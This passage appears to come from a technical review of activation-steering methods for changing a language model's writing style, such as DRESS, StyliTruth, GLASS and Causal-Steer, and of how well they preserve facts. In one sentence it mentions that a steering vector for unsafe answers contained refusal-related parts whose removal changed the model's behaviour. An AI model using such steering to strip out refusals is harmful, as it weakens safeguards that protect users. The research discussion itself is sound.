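Both runs process the same text, so whatever the original model computes about Alex, his headphones and his order number is present in both activations and cancels exactly. The adapted model's activation can be written as h(W₀, d) + a(d), where a(d) is the adapter's effect on text d. Subtracting the original model's activation, h(W₀, d), leaves only a(d). If the two runs used different texts, the difference in their content would also remain.

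But a(d), the adapter's effect on the activation for text d, can also carry content. For small changes, Wang and colleagues approximate it as J(d)·ΔW, where J(d) describes how sensitive the activation is to each weight and ΔW is the change in the weights. J depends on the text, so the adapter's effect varies from text to text. ΔW depends on the training collection, so if every empathetic text in it offers a refund, the adapter will push the model towards offering refunds on any input, and the subtraction won't remove that tendency. The additional loss term doesn't help, because refunds distinguish the two collections just as well as tone does.

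Another method in their comparison, CLMI, shows that adapters learn more than style. It blends the weights of two adapters without any steering. Its answers were about 100 tokens long, the same length as its training texts, while other methods' answers were about 500.

Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the differences for the opposite style, pool everything and clean the pool in two steps. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the differences vary most, and they keep the top eight. They then take the geometric median, the point m with the smallest total distance to all the vectors x_i:

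m = argmin Σ ‖x_i − m‖

Outliers affect the geometric median less than the average. For the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, the average is 3 and the median is 1.

They use PCA because they model each difference as a constant style vector plus content noise and expect style to dominate the top components. But they take the components from the covariance matrix, which is usually computed after subtracting the average. That subtraction removes any vector that is the same in every sample, so the top components would describe the noise. The step did help in practice, and it can work if the strength of the style varies between texts or if their code skips the subtraction.

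#### The one test that rated accuracy

Wang and colleagues took 100 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, and steered the model toward complex or simple answers. GPT-4.1 rated the answers for scientific accuracy and difficulty from 1 to 10, without reference answers.

| Model and method | Complex: difficulty | Complex: accuracy | Simple: difficulty | Simple: accuracy |
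|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RepE | 4.99 | 8.41 | 4.82 | 8.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 8.00 | 7.91 | 2.85 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CLMI | 8.36 | 7.60 | 3.47 | 7.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 8.59 | 2.77 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RepE | 4.33 | 6.92 | 4.25 | 6.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAA | 6.62 | 5.53 | 1.97 | 4.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CLMI | 6.63 | 8.15 | 2.96 | 7.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Causal-Steer | 7.22 | 7.44 | 1.92 | 4.06 |

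The rows for CAA and RepE use activations averaged over all tokens. There is no unsteered row, but RepE, another steering method, produced text of nearly the same difficulty whether steered toward simple or complex text, so its scores can serve as a rough baseline. Against that baseline, Causal-Steer did not reduce accuracy when steering toward complex text, but reduced it by 1.8 points on Qwen and 2.6 on Llama when steering toward simple text. A simple explanation has to leave things out, and the judge may have marked that down. CLMI's simple answers lost less accuracy, but they were also shorter, which gave the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

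Causal-Steer had a stronger style effect and higher accuracy than CAA in all four comparisons. This is the best evidence so far that a more carefully extracted vector reduces accuracy less. Its accuracy advantage is clear for complex text (0.7 points on Qwen and 1.9 on Llama) and small for simple text (0.3 on Qwen and 0.05 on Llama).

The same-input subtraction explains only part of the improvement. On Qwen, removing the subtraction lowered accuracy from 8.59 to 7.95 for complex text and from 6.85 to 6.67 for simple text. Removing PCA instead lowered the same scores to 8.27 and 5.20.

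The sample answers contain errors that don't show up in an average rating. One question was whether electric and magnetic fields influence time and space. According to general relativity they do, because their energy curves spacetime. At a mild setting, the model gave this account. Steered toward simplicity, it wrote that the energy of light curves spacetime but that static fields don't usually do so. At the complex extreme, it attributed the influence of electromagnetism to "recent interpretations and extensions" of the theory, although this influence has been part of general relativity since the beginning. Wang and colleagues present the three answers as one explanation at three levels of difficulty.

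They also applied a formality vector made from English texts to a German question about whether another financial crisis will come. In the informal version, the model called the next crisis a "Finanzspielzeug" (financial toy) and went on to mention nightcaps and sandcastles. The vector seems to carry childishness along with informality, though they take the result as a sign that it works across languages.

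### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder offers a different route, because it could make the content in an activation visible. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a long list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as an apology or an order number. Someone could then keep the style features and set the content features to zero.

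GLASS, the method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, propose, doesn't make this selection. They run an author's past texts through Llama-3-8B and an autoencoder with 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, about 131,000. They average the features over all N tokens and decode the average z̄. Decoding is linear, so

v = W_d z̄ + b_d = (1/N) Σ ĥ_j

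The resulting vector, v, is the average of the rebuilt activations. If the autoencoder rebuilt them perfectly, v would be the average of the author's original activations, including the author's usual topics and the features common to all ordinary prose. The calculation doesn't even use a neutral answer for comparison, as StyleVector does.

On paper titles, the autoencoder version had more word overlap (0.462) than a plain average of activations (0.440) or the model with no personalization (0.443). The gain must come from losing what the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The lost part may be mostly content, or the loss may only change the vector's length and therefore its effective strength.

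GLASS adds a second vector for each kind of request that the author has answered. It clusters past requests by their vocabulary and, within each cluster, subtracts the activations of a neutral text from those of the author's own text. A model that has seen examples from other users writes the neutral text. This accounts for authors who write differently in different situations, but the vectors still carry much the same content as StyleVector's.

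In tests on 200 users and four tasks, GLASS scored highest on 11 of 12 measures. These measured word overlap and GPT-5's rating of how well the text matched the author. On the paper-title task, GLASS had a ROUGE-L score of 0.430, compared with 0.394 for StyleVector and 0.388 without personalization. When Chen and colleagues changed the topics and lengths of the past texts, overlap fell less with autoencoder features than with other methods.

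They conclude that GLASS separates style from content better, but their ratings give some reason to doubt this. One of the judge's five criteria is how closely a text's choice and emphasis of content match the author's. In all four tasks, GLASS's lead over StyleVector was slightly larger on this criterion than on consistency of style. One would expect this if the vector also carried the author's content.

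Neither measure penalises false statements, and some statements in the printed examples are doubtful. In a product review, the real author had used the product for "more than two weeks", but the steered model wrote "a few months" and the unsteered model gave no duration. For a news story about Facebook and Instagram removing posts that offered abortion pills, the steered model wrote a headline about them removing "posts about abortion", a much broader claim.

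Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, take apart the vector itself. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, matches each token activation from the target texts with the most similar one from the comparison texts and subtracts. They then train a small autoencoder, with no constant term in its decoder, on these differences. It rebuilds each difference v_i as a sum of a few recurring parts w_k with weights f_k that are never negative:

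v_i ≈ f_1·w_1 + f_2·w_2 + …

To find out what one part of the style vector does, they steer a model with that part alone and have a second model describe how the answers change. They can then remove any unwanted part from the original vector.

In their example, a vector for unsafe answers contained parts related to refusing requests, and removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This is promising for style vectors, because a part that adds vouchers or restaurant food could be removed the same way. But their two datasets contrast medical questions with general ones and unsafe answers with safe ones, so the experiments don't show whether removing content from a style vector preserves names, numbers or true answers. Their filter would also need changing, because it keeps parts with a specific, recognisable meaning and may discard the subtle shifts of style or tone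 that someone steering style would want.

### Choosing a method

When parallel texts exist, a difference of averages is the method to try first, after a string search has removed the pairs whose facts differ. Averaging activations over all the tokens of each answer is probably better than using only the last token. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen, CAA with the last token gave difficulty scores of 5.4 for complex text and 4.2 for simple text, while averaging gave 8.0 and 2.9. If the steered text is weak or clumsy, Causal-Steer's cleaning steps are worth trying before collecting more pairs.

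When only one author's texts exist, StyleVector is the natural choice, with one change. The model rewrites the author's answers in a plain style, keeping every fact and every offer, instead of answering the old prompts afresh. The refund date and the voucher then appear on both sides and cancel. This variant turns the problem into the parallel case with one model call per text, but none of these studies tested it. SteerX's extra steps are hard to justify because its measured gains over StyleVector are so small. GLASS is worth considering if the author writes in several distinct registers and someone will check the output for borrowed content.

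*Neither exists.* A company that knows only that it wants an empathetic tone can have a model write a plain and an empathetic reply from the same list of facts, and check both against the list. The vector may then capture the model's idea of empathy instead of the way good support agents write. If the company has genuine empathetic messages and unrelated plain ones, Causal-Steer can use them as they are, but it requires training two adapters. Causal-Steer also has a version that needs only one collection of texts and one adapter. On Llama, that version scored higher on accuracy than the full method, with 7.9 against 7.4 for complex text and 5.2 against 4.1 for simple text. The collection should cover many products and problems, because the adapter will learn whatever its texts have in common.

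## Separating the style direction from the truth direction

Careful extraction removes content that a style vector picked up from its source texts, but it can't help where the model itself uses the same directions for style and for telling true answers from false ones. Some attention heads appear to do this. Two methods address the problem by controlling the directions in which they steer each head. DRESS steers only along directions in which styled and plain text differ. StyliTruth builds on DRESS and also steers toward true answers.

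### DRESS: steering within a style subspace

In *DRESSing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from pairs of answers to the same question, one styled and one plain. GPT-4 wrote modern versions of lines from Shakespeare's plays and Shakespearean versions of ordinary questions and answers. The ordinary questions add topics that no character in a play would discuss. The researchers built a similar collection for *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

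They then train a probe for every attention head. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the head's output a at the last token of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is styled:

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·a))

where θ is a list of learned weights. Each probe learns from four fifths of the data and is tested on the rest. Only the 64 heads with the most accurate probes get steered, out of 1,600 in their model, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

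In that model, a head's output is a list of 128 numbers. For each pair, Ma and colleagues subtract the plain output from the styled one to get a difference d_i, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix D. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes D as a sum:

D = σ₁s₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂s₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vector v₁ is the unit vector along which the differences are largest, meaning that it maximises the sum of (d_i · v)² over all pairs, and σ₁² is that maximum. The vector v₂ does the same among unit vectors perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The first K of these vectors span the style subspace, and Ma and colleagues use K = 16.

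During generation, they add a push along each of these directions:

a′ = a + α₁v₁ + … + α_K v_K, with α_j = λ(1 + γ_j)β_j

Here β_j = d̄ · v_j measures how far the average difference d̄ extends along v_j. The adaptive factor γ_j is the cosine between v_j and ā⁺ − a, the gap between the average styled output and the current one. It's meant to strengthen the steering when the current token is still far from the style. The overall strength λ is 3.

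If every γ_j is zero, the pushes add up to λ times the part of d̄ that lies in the style subspace. DRESS then applies the basic recipe inside 64 heads, but leaves out any part of the average difference that lies outside the 16 style directions. The adaptive factor changes this only modestly. The γ_j are cosines with 16 perpendicular directions, so their squares add up to at most 1, and a typical γ_j is at most 0.25.

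The formula for γ_j also has a flaw as printed. SVD doesn't fix the sign of v_j, so v_j and −v_j are equally valid. Reversing v_j leaves β_j v_j unchanged but reverses γ_j, so whether the factor strengthens or weakens the push depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. The code may avoid this by making every v_j point toward the style. Even so, the factor raised the overall style score (OA) in practice, from 0.238 to 0.291 in Chinese and from 0.269 to 0.289 in English.

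Ma and colleagues expect the subspace to protect meaning because two directions in a very large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. This argument is weaker for a whole subspace in a head with 128 dimensions. On average, a random direction has 16/128 of its squared length inside a 16-dimensional subspace, so its projection onto that subspace is about 35 percent as long as the direction itself. Even content unrelated to style therefore overlaps noticeably with the directions that DRESS steers.

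The experiments support DRESS as a way to produce style. GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 10 for style and for how well they responded to the question, but it was not asked to judge whether they were true. DRESS scored 8.85 in English and 7.96 in Chinese, compared with 8.58 and 7.48 for a prompt that asked for the style and included three examples. With only about 40 of the roughly 4,000 training pairs, DRESS still scored 7.82 in Chinese.

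### StyliTruth: adding a push toward truth

Shen and colleagues keep most of this procedure and run it twice, once for style and once for truth:

1. Collect two sets of pairs. The style pairs come from Ma and colleagues. The 2,312 truth pairs each combine a TruthfulQA question with one true and one false answer.
2. Train two probes for every head, one for style and one for truth, and select the H most accurate heads for each. Some heads make both lists, and these are the shared heads.
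3. In each selected head, use SVD to find K directions for the property it was selected for.
4. In the shared heads, remove the style subspace from the truth differences before looking for truth directions.
5. At every token, push the style heads toward the style, the truth heads toward truth, and the shared heads toward both.

Step 4 is the new part. If V_s is the matrix whose columns are the K style directions, and D_t holds the truth differences, then

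P = I − V_s V_sᵀ and D̃_t = D_t P

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by P deletes everything that lies along the style directions. SVD of D̃_t therefore gives truth directions that are all perpendicular to the style subspace.

The push in step 5 has the same form for style and truth:

a′ = a + g · Σ (σ_j / m) · [(ā⁺ − a) · v_j] · v_j

where m = 128 is the size of the head's output, ā⁺ is the average output on styled (or true) answers, and g is an adjustable strength, with separate values for style and truth. The push grows with the distance that the current output still has to travel. Since v_j appears twice, its sign doesn't matter, which removes the flaw in DRESS.

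But changing from β_j to σ_j may also remove some content. Suppose that along v₃, half of the styled answers contain more information about an order than their plain partners, and the other half contain less. The average difference is then zero, so DRESS doesn't push along v₃. But σ₃ is large because the individual differences are large, so StyliTruth pulls every token toward the average styled answer along v₃. If gσ₃/m is 0.3, the pull removes 30 percent of the difference between the current token and that average along v₃. If the token carries part of an order number, the pull could remove some of that information. Shen and colleagues didn't measure this.

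Because σ_j is computed from a sum over pairs, it grows with the square root of the number of pairs. Someone who collects four times as many similar pairs therefore unintentionally doubles the push, and has to halve g to compensate.

### What the projection protects

The projection changes only the truth directions, so a style push can still move a head's output along the original truth direction. Shen and colleagues nevertheless present the result as independent control of style and truth.

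Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the style direction be s = (1, 0) and the truth direction t = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Suppose that s happens to point from Shakespearean to modern English, so steering toward Shakespeare is a push of −1 along s. The output moves by (−1, 0), and its position along t changes by

(−1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = −0.6

Removing the style component from t leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. This is the new truth direction. The damage remains until the output is also pushed by 0.75 along (0, 1), which restores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 along t. The output has then moved by (−1, 0.75), with the full change in style and no change along t.

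Without the projection, a push of 0.6 along t would also restore the truth, but it would move the output by 0.36 along s, which cancels 36 percent of the change in style. In this example, then, a truth push of the right size corrects the style push's effect on truth, and the projection keeps that correction from weakening the style change.

One of the checks in Shen and colleagues' paper does not test whether steered answers stay true. The activations of styled and ordinary answers differ in a head's original truth subspace but largely overlap in the projected one. Shen and colleagues interpret this overlap as successful separation. But the overlap is almost automatic because the projection has deleted the main directions in which the two groups differ, and the plot would look the same even if every steered answer were false.

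Their experiments with different strengths of push are more informative. When the style push was strong, a stronger truth push increased the share of true and informative answers, up to a point. Without a style push, strengthening the truth push made little difference. One would expect this if the truth push compensates for damage the style push still does. Too strong a truth push lowered the score that combines truth and style.

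A more direct remedy would be to remove the truth direction from the style push. In the example, s − (s · t)t = (0.64, −0.48), and a push of any strength along this vector leaves the position along t unchanged. Scaled to give the same change in style, it moves the output by (−1, 0.75), exactly as before, but without a separate truth push to tune. However, removing a large truth subspace could also remove much of the style. Shen and colleagues report no variant that tests this.

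### How much of the truth direction remains

The projection also discards part of the truth differences. Shen and colleagues estimate that it removes K/m of their squared length, which they call negligible because K is much smaller than m. But their best results came with K = 64, and each head's output has m = 128 dimensions, so the estimated loss is one half.

The estimate also assumes that the truth differences are not particularly aligned with the style subspace. The cosines that Shen and colleagues measured are evidence against this in the shared heads, the only ones where they apply the projection. If style and truth directions overlap more there than unrelated directions would, the loss is probably larger than K/m.

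Surprisingly, the loss hardly seems to matter. As the estimated loss rises from 12.5 percent (K = 16) to 75 percent (K = 96), the number of true and informative answers in the Chinese test goes from 35 out of 72 to about 36. It is also 36 with K = 48 and K = 64.

With K = 128, the style subspace fills the whole head and P is zero. If the code follows the formulas, the shared heads then get no truth push, and only the heads selected for truth alone still push toward true answers. The model still gave 30 acceptable answers, six fewer than with the best setting, and that difference could be due to chance. The truth push in the shared heads, which is all the projection changes, may therefore contribute little.

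### Scores

The table compares the two methods on the four models that Shen and colleagues tested. "True" is short for true and informative.

| Model and test | DRESS: style | DRESS: true | StyliTruth: style | StyliTruth: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B, Shakespeare | 0.975 | 0.333 | 0.975 | 0.389 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, *Red Chamber* | 0.988 | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.500 |
| Qwen2-7B, Shakespeare | 0.925 | 0.236 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
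| Qwen2-7B, *Red Chamber* | 0.975 | 0.375 | 0.925 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Shakespeare | 0.988 | 0.264 | 0.950 | 0.361 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *Red Chamber* | 0.863 | 0.458 | 0.863 | 0.514 |
| Llama3-8B, Shakespeare | 0.775 | 0.208 | 0.888 | 0.325 |
| Llama3-8B, *Red Chamber* | 0.750 | 0.403 | 0.850 | 0.417 |

On the main model, Qwen-1.5-14B, StyliTruth gave 28 acceptable answers in the Shakespeare test and DRESS gave 24. Chance could easily explain that gap, since the 95 percent range for the difference runs from about −10 to 21 percentage points. In the Chinese test, StyliTruth gave 36 acceptable answers and DRESS gave 22. Chance is an unlikely explanation there, since the range runs from about 4 to 35 points.

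Most of the other gaps are too small to be convincing alone, but StyliTruth leads in all eight rows, by 9.6 points on average. Both methods averaged about 0.90 on style, so a weaker style doesn't explain the lead. The rows aren't independent evidence if the models answered the same questions, and no whole number of answers out of 72 gives the Llama score of 0.325. Still, StyliTruth probably preserves more true answers than DRESS on this benchmark.

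Without steering, the main model gave 49 acceptable answers in Chinese. Compared with that baseline, DRESS lost 27 and StyliTruth lost 13, so StyliTruth prevented about half of the loss seen with DRESS.

Much of StyliTruth's improvement over DRESS in the Chinese test came from answering more of the questions. GPT-4o judged 56 of StyliTruth's answers informative, against 29 for DRESS, and 37 true, against 25. The truth push may explain this, because it moves activations toward the average true answer in TruthfulQA, which is a direct statement, while a character in a novel is more likely to avoid the question.

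StyliTruth also had an advantage because it used truth pairs, while the methods it was compared with steered toward the style without them. These pairs came from the same benchmark as the test questions. Shen and colleagues mention data splits but don't describe them, so it isn't clear whether they kept the test questions out of the truth pairs. Even if they did, the truth direction could partly be a direction for rejecting popular misconceptions, which would be less useful when a customer asks whether headphones survive rain.

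Shen and colleagues may also have run DRESS under worse conditions than its inventors, Ma and colleagues, did. They report a fluency score of 0.217 for DRESS in Chinese, while Ma and colleagues report 0.424 on the same model. An unsuitable steering strength isn't the only possible reason for the gap, because the two teams used different questions and StyliTruth also scored only 0.257.

### What each part contributes

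Shen and colleagues also removed parts of their method in the Chinese test. Without the projection, the number of acceptable answers fell from 36 to 23. The 95 percent range for this difference is about 2 to 34 percentage points, so the projection probably helps, but the evidence isn't strong.

Style steering alone had already given roughly 24 acceptable answers, so also steering toward truth without the projection brought no improvement.

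The two-dimensional example predicts that a truth push without the projection restores the truth and weakens the style. The overall style score did fall, from 0.155 to 0.110, but the truth score fell too. Perhaps the two pushes oppose each other in the shared heads, because the style push moves toward the average styled answer and the truth push moves toward the average true answer, which is in plain language. If so, leaving the truth push out of the shared heads might work about as well as the projection. The result with K = 128 also suggests this, and it would be easy to test.

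Steering in two passes worked badly. The model first wrote a styled answer, and a second pass then applied only the truth push. The overall style score dropped from 0.123 to 0.016, while the share of true and informative answers rose only from 0.331 to 0.347. The result was mostly plain text that was still wrong, probably because the second pass restated an answer that already contained the error.

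The paper gives a truth score of 0.2017 for a version with the same strength at every token, almost certainly a misprint for 0.2917. The printed score isn't a multiple of 1/72, and together with the style score of 0.1079 it would give a combined score of 0.141, not the 0.1575 in the same row. A truth score of 0.2917, or 21 of 72 answers, gives 0.1575. The error appears in both the preprint by Shen and colleagues and the conference version.

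Adapting the strength to each token therefore seems to account for 15 acceptable answers, not 21 or 22. Even 15 may be too high, because without the adaptive factor the printed formula doesn't determine whether the push along v_j goes toward the style or away from it, and the paper doesn't explain how the constant version sets the direction.

Steering more heads lowered the scores for both style and truth. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra heads have less to do with either property, so changing them mainly harms the model's general ability.

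### Supplied facts

Neither team counted names, numbers or other details that a prompt supplies. Their training pairs and sample answers give a few hints.

In one of the training pairs printed by Ma and colleagues, a user has a budget of $2,000 for a trip. The plain answer repeats the amount, but GPT-4's Shakespearean version changes this to "two thousand crowns". If GPT-4 replaced modern currencies throughout the collection, the style subspace could include that change, and the probes would use it to identify style. Restricting steering to the subspace can't remove a factual change that the styled texts share.

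The sample answers are mixed. When asked to schedule a meeting with the user's boss for next Monday at 2PM, the model steered with DRESS kept the day and time, which the unsteered model left out. Another prompt was about a Venetian, a scholar and a soldier, who once visited with the Marquess of Montferrat. The unsteered model kept all three descriptions but wrongly described the visitor as a woman. With DRESS, the model made the same mistake and also left out that the visitor was a soldier, so only the omission can be an effect of steering.

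There is no obvious reason StyliTruth's truth push would protect such details, because it comes from general-knowledge questions. Someone could instead build pairs of replies in which one copies the details from a customer's message correctly and the other alters them. Averaging over many pairs would cancel out the random digits and might leave a direction for faithful copying. A separate experiment would have to test whether a model has such a direction and whether pushing along it would keep Alex's order number intact.

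## Steering fewer parts of the model, fewer tokens and with less force

DRESS and StyliTruth change the steering direction. Someone who already has a style vector can also apply it to only a few parts of the model or a few tokens, or with less force. The studies that tried this measured coherence, toxicity, honesty or exam scores, so we still mostly have to infer its effect on names and numbers.

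### Where to steer: three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues looked for where a persona enters the model. They made a vector for each persona from 200 answers, half generated under system prompts that asked for the persona and half under neutral ones, and compared the vector's direction across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when the attention output of layer 20 was added to the residual stream, and then stayed nearly constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp turn came at layer 14.

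They then ranked the heads in that layer. The attention output of a layer is the sum of what its heads add to the residual stream. Let u_i be the average of what head i adds on persona answers minus the average of what it adds on neutral answers, and let u be the sum of all the u_i. The head's contribution score is

s_i = u_i · u

The heads' scores add up to ‖u‖², so s_i/‖u‖² is the share of the layer's persona vector that head i supplies. If a layer had three heads with u₁ = (3, 0), u₂ = (1, 1) and u₃ = (0, −1), then u would be (4, 0) and the scores would be 12, 4 and 0. The first head would supply 75 percent of the vector and the third would supply none.

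The highest-scoring heads were 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Recomputing the scores is safer than copying these numbers into code, because one of their lists for Llama includes both head 0 and head 32. Each layer of that model has only 32 heads, so the list can't be numbered consistently from either 0 or 1. Two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, had such heads in several layers, so the search may need to cover more than one layer.

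#### Comparison with the residual stream

Izawa and colleagues compared places to steer by trying many strengths at each and calculating the average persona score, from 0 to 100, that steering could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The table gives the more conservative of their two versions of this score, for adding a persona to a neutral prompt.

| Model and persona | Residual stream, end of layer | Residual stream, after attention | Three heads |
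|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, humorous | 10.7 | 12.4 | 40.8 |
| Qwen, passionate | 90.0 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen, "loser" | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama, humorous | 5.5 | 20.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama, passionate | 83.4 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama, "loser" | 10.9 | 20.5 | 23.2 |

The gain is large for humour and small for the other two personas. In the less conservative version, which also covers the three safety-related personas and removing a persona, steering the three heads worked best in 20 of 24 comparisons.

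Steering three heads is equivalent to ordinary steering right after the attention of layer 20, with a different vector. A fixed matrix converts each head's output into a vector that is added to the residual stream, so adding a constant to the three outputs adds the constant vector α(u₃ + u₅ + u₂₈) to the stream. This vector is still added at the digits of an order number. Its advantage over the middle column must therefore come from leaving out everything that earlier layers and the other heads contributed. If some of that was content, the three-head vector should cause fewer inventions, but the method does not protect a value while the model copies it.

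#### The claim about facts

According to Izawa and colleagues, these heads change style "with minimal impact on factual content or instruction following". Their main evidence is an experiment in which they asked Qwen for a persona in the system prompt and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. The persona score fell sharply, but MMLU accuracy didn't. Accuracy also held steady when they zeroed random heads, so this result isn't specific to the style heads. It shows that Qwen can answer MMLU questions without these heads, but not that steering strongly through them is harmless.

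Their MMLU results under steering contradict one another. According to the main text, steering the three heads gave the most robust results on every general measure when amplifying humour, passion or the "loser" persona. According to the appendix captions, steering the residual stream preserved MMLU and instruction-following better when adding a persona to a neutral prompt. The second case applies to a company that adds an empathetic tone to a neutral prompt. MMLU is also a weak test of whether steering preserves the facts in a written reply.

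The hallucinating persona, defined as making up facts to appear knowledgeable, gives more direct grounds for doubt. In Llama, it uses the same three heads as humour, while in Qwen it has its own heads in layer 19. A humour vector in the shared heads could therefore also make the model invent things, if it points partly in the same direction as the hallucination vector. The paper doesn't give the cosine between the two. Running its existing judge prompt, which rates the degree of fabrication in a reply, on the humorous and passionate replies would have tested the claim much better.

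One of Izawa and colleagues' examples, from steering the residual stream, shows why the coherence score can't detect changed facts. The task was to write a post asking neighbours to support a bookshop. The unsteered post doesn't name the shop. With the passionate vector at α = 1, the post calls it "Book Nook" and scores 92 for coherence. At a higher strength, the name becomes "The Book of Hope". At least one of these names must be invented. In a summary for lay readers, Izawa and colleagues go further than their results and describe the method as "perfectly preserving" the model's ability to write clear and logical text.

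### Choosing heads by their effect on the text

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose heads by how much they change the probability of a whole answer. One of their three tasks is turning prose into verse, which makes this one of the few head-selection methods tested on writing style. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question twice, once with an instruction to respond in prose and once in verse, and keep both answers.
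2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with the output it had on the verse prompt.
3. Measure the probability of each of the two answers.
4. Repeat this for every head and for 50 such pairs, and steer only the heads with the largest effects.

The effect of a head is

IE = log p(verse answer) − log p(prose answer)

where both probabilities come from the run with the replaced output. A full measure of the effect would subtract the same difference without the replacement, but that number is identical for every head and doesn't alter the ranking.

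Measuring every head this way takes many runs, so they also tested a gradient-based approximation that needs only three passes through the model per pair. Its printed formula subtracts the verse activation from the prose activation. This order appears to be reversed and would rank the least useful heads first.

On three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering attention heads chosen by their effect worked better than steering heads chosen by probes, as long as few heads were steered. DRESS and StyliTruth both choose their heads with probes, so they might benefit from choosing them by effect instead. But the judge scored only whether the reply was in verse, on topic and fluent. The new prompts for the verse task were also creative-writing prompts, which contain few facts that steering could change.

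The ranking can also favour heads that carry content. In the paper's example, the verse answer to "What is time?" describes a river and the prose answer describes a flow of events. A head that brings in the river raises the probability of the verse answer and so ranks higher.

One of their steering methods could erase facts supplied in the prompt, because it replaces a head's output at each prompt position with a scaled average over the verse prompts. If that output carried part of Alex's order number, the head no longer passes it on. Adding a difference of averages at least keeps the original output in the sum.

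The same procedure could find heads to avoid. A tester would take a correct reply to Alex, replace one head's output at a time and measure how far the probability of "ORD-1234" falls. The tester would then steer only the heads that strongly affect the verse and barely affect the order number.

### When to steer: tokens that don't need it

A second group of methods decides at each token how much to steer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the push by a gate g between 0 and 1. For a style vector, this gives

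h′ = h + g(h)·αv, with g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·h + β)))

In DSAS, the gate's weights θ and β are trained separately for each layer to distinguish texts with an unwanted behaviour from neutral texts. Tokens that resemble the unwanted texts are steered at nearly full strength, and those that resemble the neutral texts are barely steered. The method was tested on toxic language and on concepts in generated images, but not on writing style. In the reported toxicity results, it balanced removing toxic language with keeping the model useful better than uniform steering or three other conditional methods did.

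If the company wants to change a plain style, training the gate to open on plain text wouldn't help much, because it would open for nearly every word of a plain reply, including the order number. The company could instead train the gate to open for ordinary wording and close for names and numbers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train on the average activation of a whole text because it's often unclear which words make a text toxic. For names and numbers, a string search can label every token.

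In the earlier example of an eight-token identifier, steering at α = 4 reduced the chance of a correct copy from 92 to 81 percent. A gate value of 0.05 on those tokens would cut the effective strength to 0.2 and bring the chance back to about 92 percent. This assumes that steering the surrounding words doesn't disturb the copying.

#### Steering only below a threshold

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a threshold instead of a gradual gate. They train a classifier on answers with and without a trait, which gives a unit vector v and a boundary m. For each token they compute ρ = h · v, the activation's position along v. If ρ is at or above m, the token already shows the trait and they leave it alone. Otherwise they use one of two rules:

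- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the token to a fixed target s, so the push is s − ρ.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) moves it across the boundary in proportion to its distance, so the push is 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1, the token lands as far above the boundary as it was below.

Suppose m = 2, s = 10 and α = 3. A token at −1 gets a push of 11 from StTP and 18 from StMP. A token at 1.9, just under the boundary, gets a push of 8.1 from StTP but only 0.6 from StMP.

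Their two main tests were on honesty and compassion. The honesty test measured whether a model would admit a mistake, which isn't a matter of style. Compassion is close to the empathetic tone of a support reply. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that made it dismissive, steered it toward compassion and had a judge score its replies to 40 people in distress. The table also shows MMLU accuracy, which was 82.2 percent without steering.

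| Version | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive prompt, no steering | 25 | 88 | |
| Same vector at every token | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| StTP | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |
| Compassionate prompt, no steering | 81 | 94 | |

StMP's replies were somewhat less compassionate, but its exam score barely fell, while the fixed vector's fell by about seven points. In ten-turn conversations, the fixed vector also raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply from about 4 to 18 percent, while the share stayed stable with StMP. A prompt asking for compassion scored higher than any of the three steering methods, but it replaced the dismissive prompt that the steering methods had to overcome.

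The exam result for StMP is weaker evidence about facts than it seems. Exam questions aren't dismissive, so many of their tokens probably lie above the boundary, where StMP does nothing. With honesty steering, exam tokens in Llama fell around or below the boundary, and StTP pushed them as if they were dishonest. MMLU accuracy dropped to 65.8 percent with StTP, but only to 78.9 percent with StMP.

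The effect on supplied facts depends on where the tokens of a name or number lie relative to the classifier's boundary. Order numbers appear in both empathetic and plain replies, so a classifier trained on such replies might place their digits near the boundary. StMP would then barely change them, while StTP would push the digits just below the boundary nearly as hard as any other token. A company can check this before steering by running correct plain replies through the model and computing ρ for every token of every listed value.

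#### Steering the reply but not the prompt

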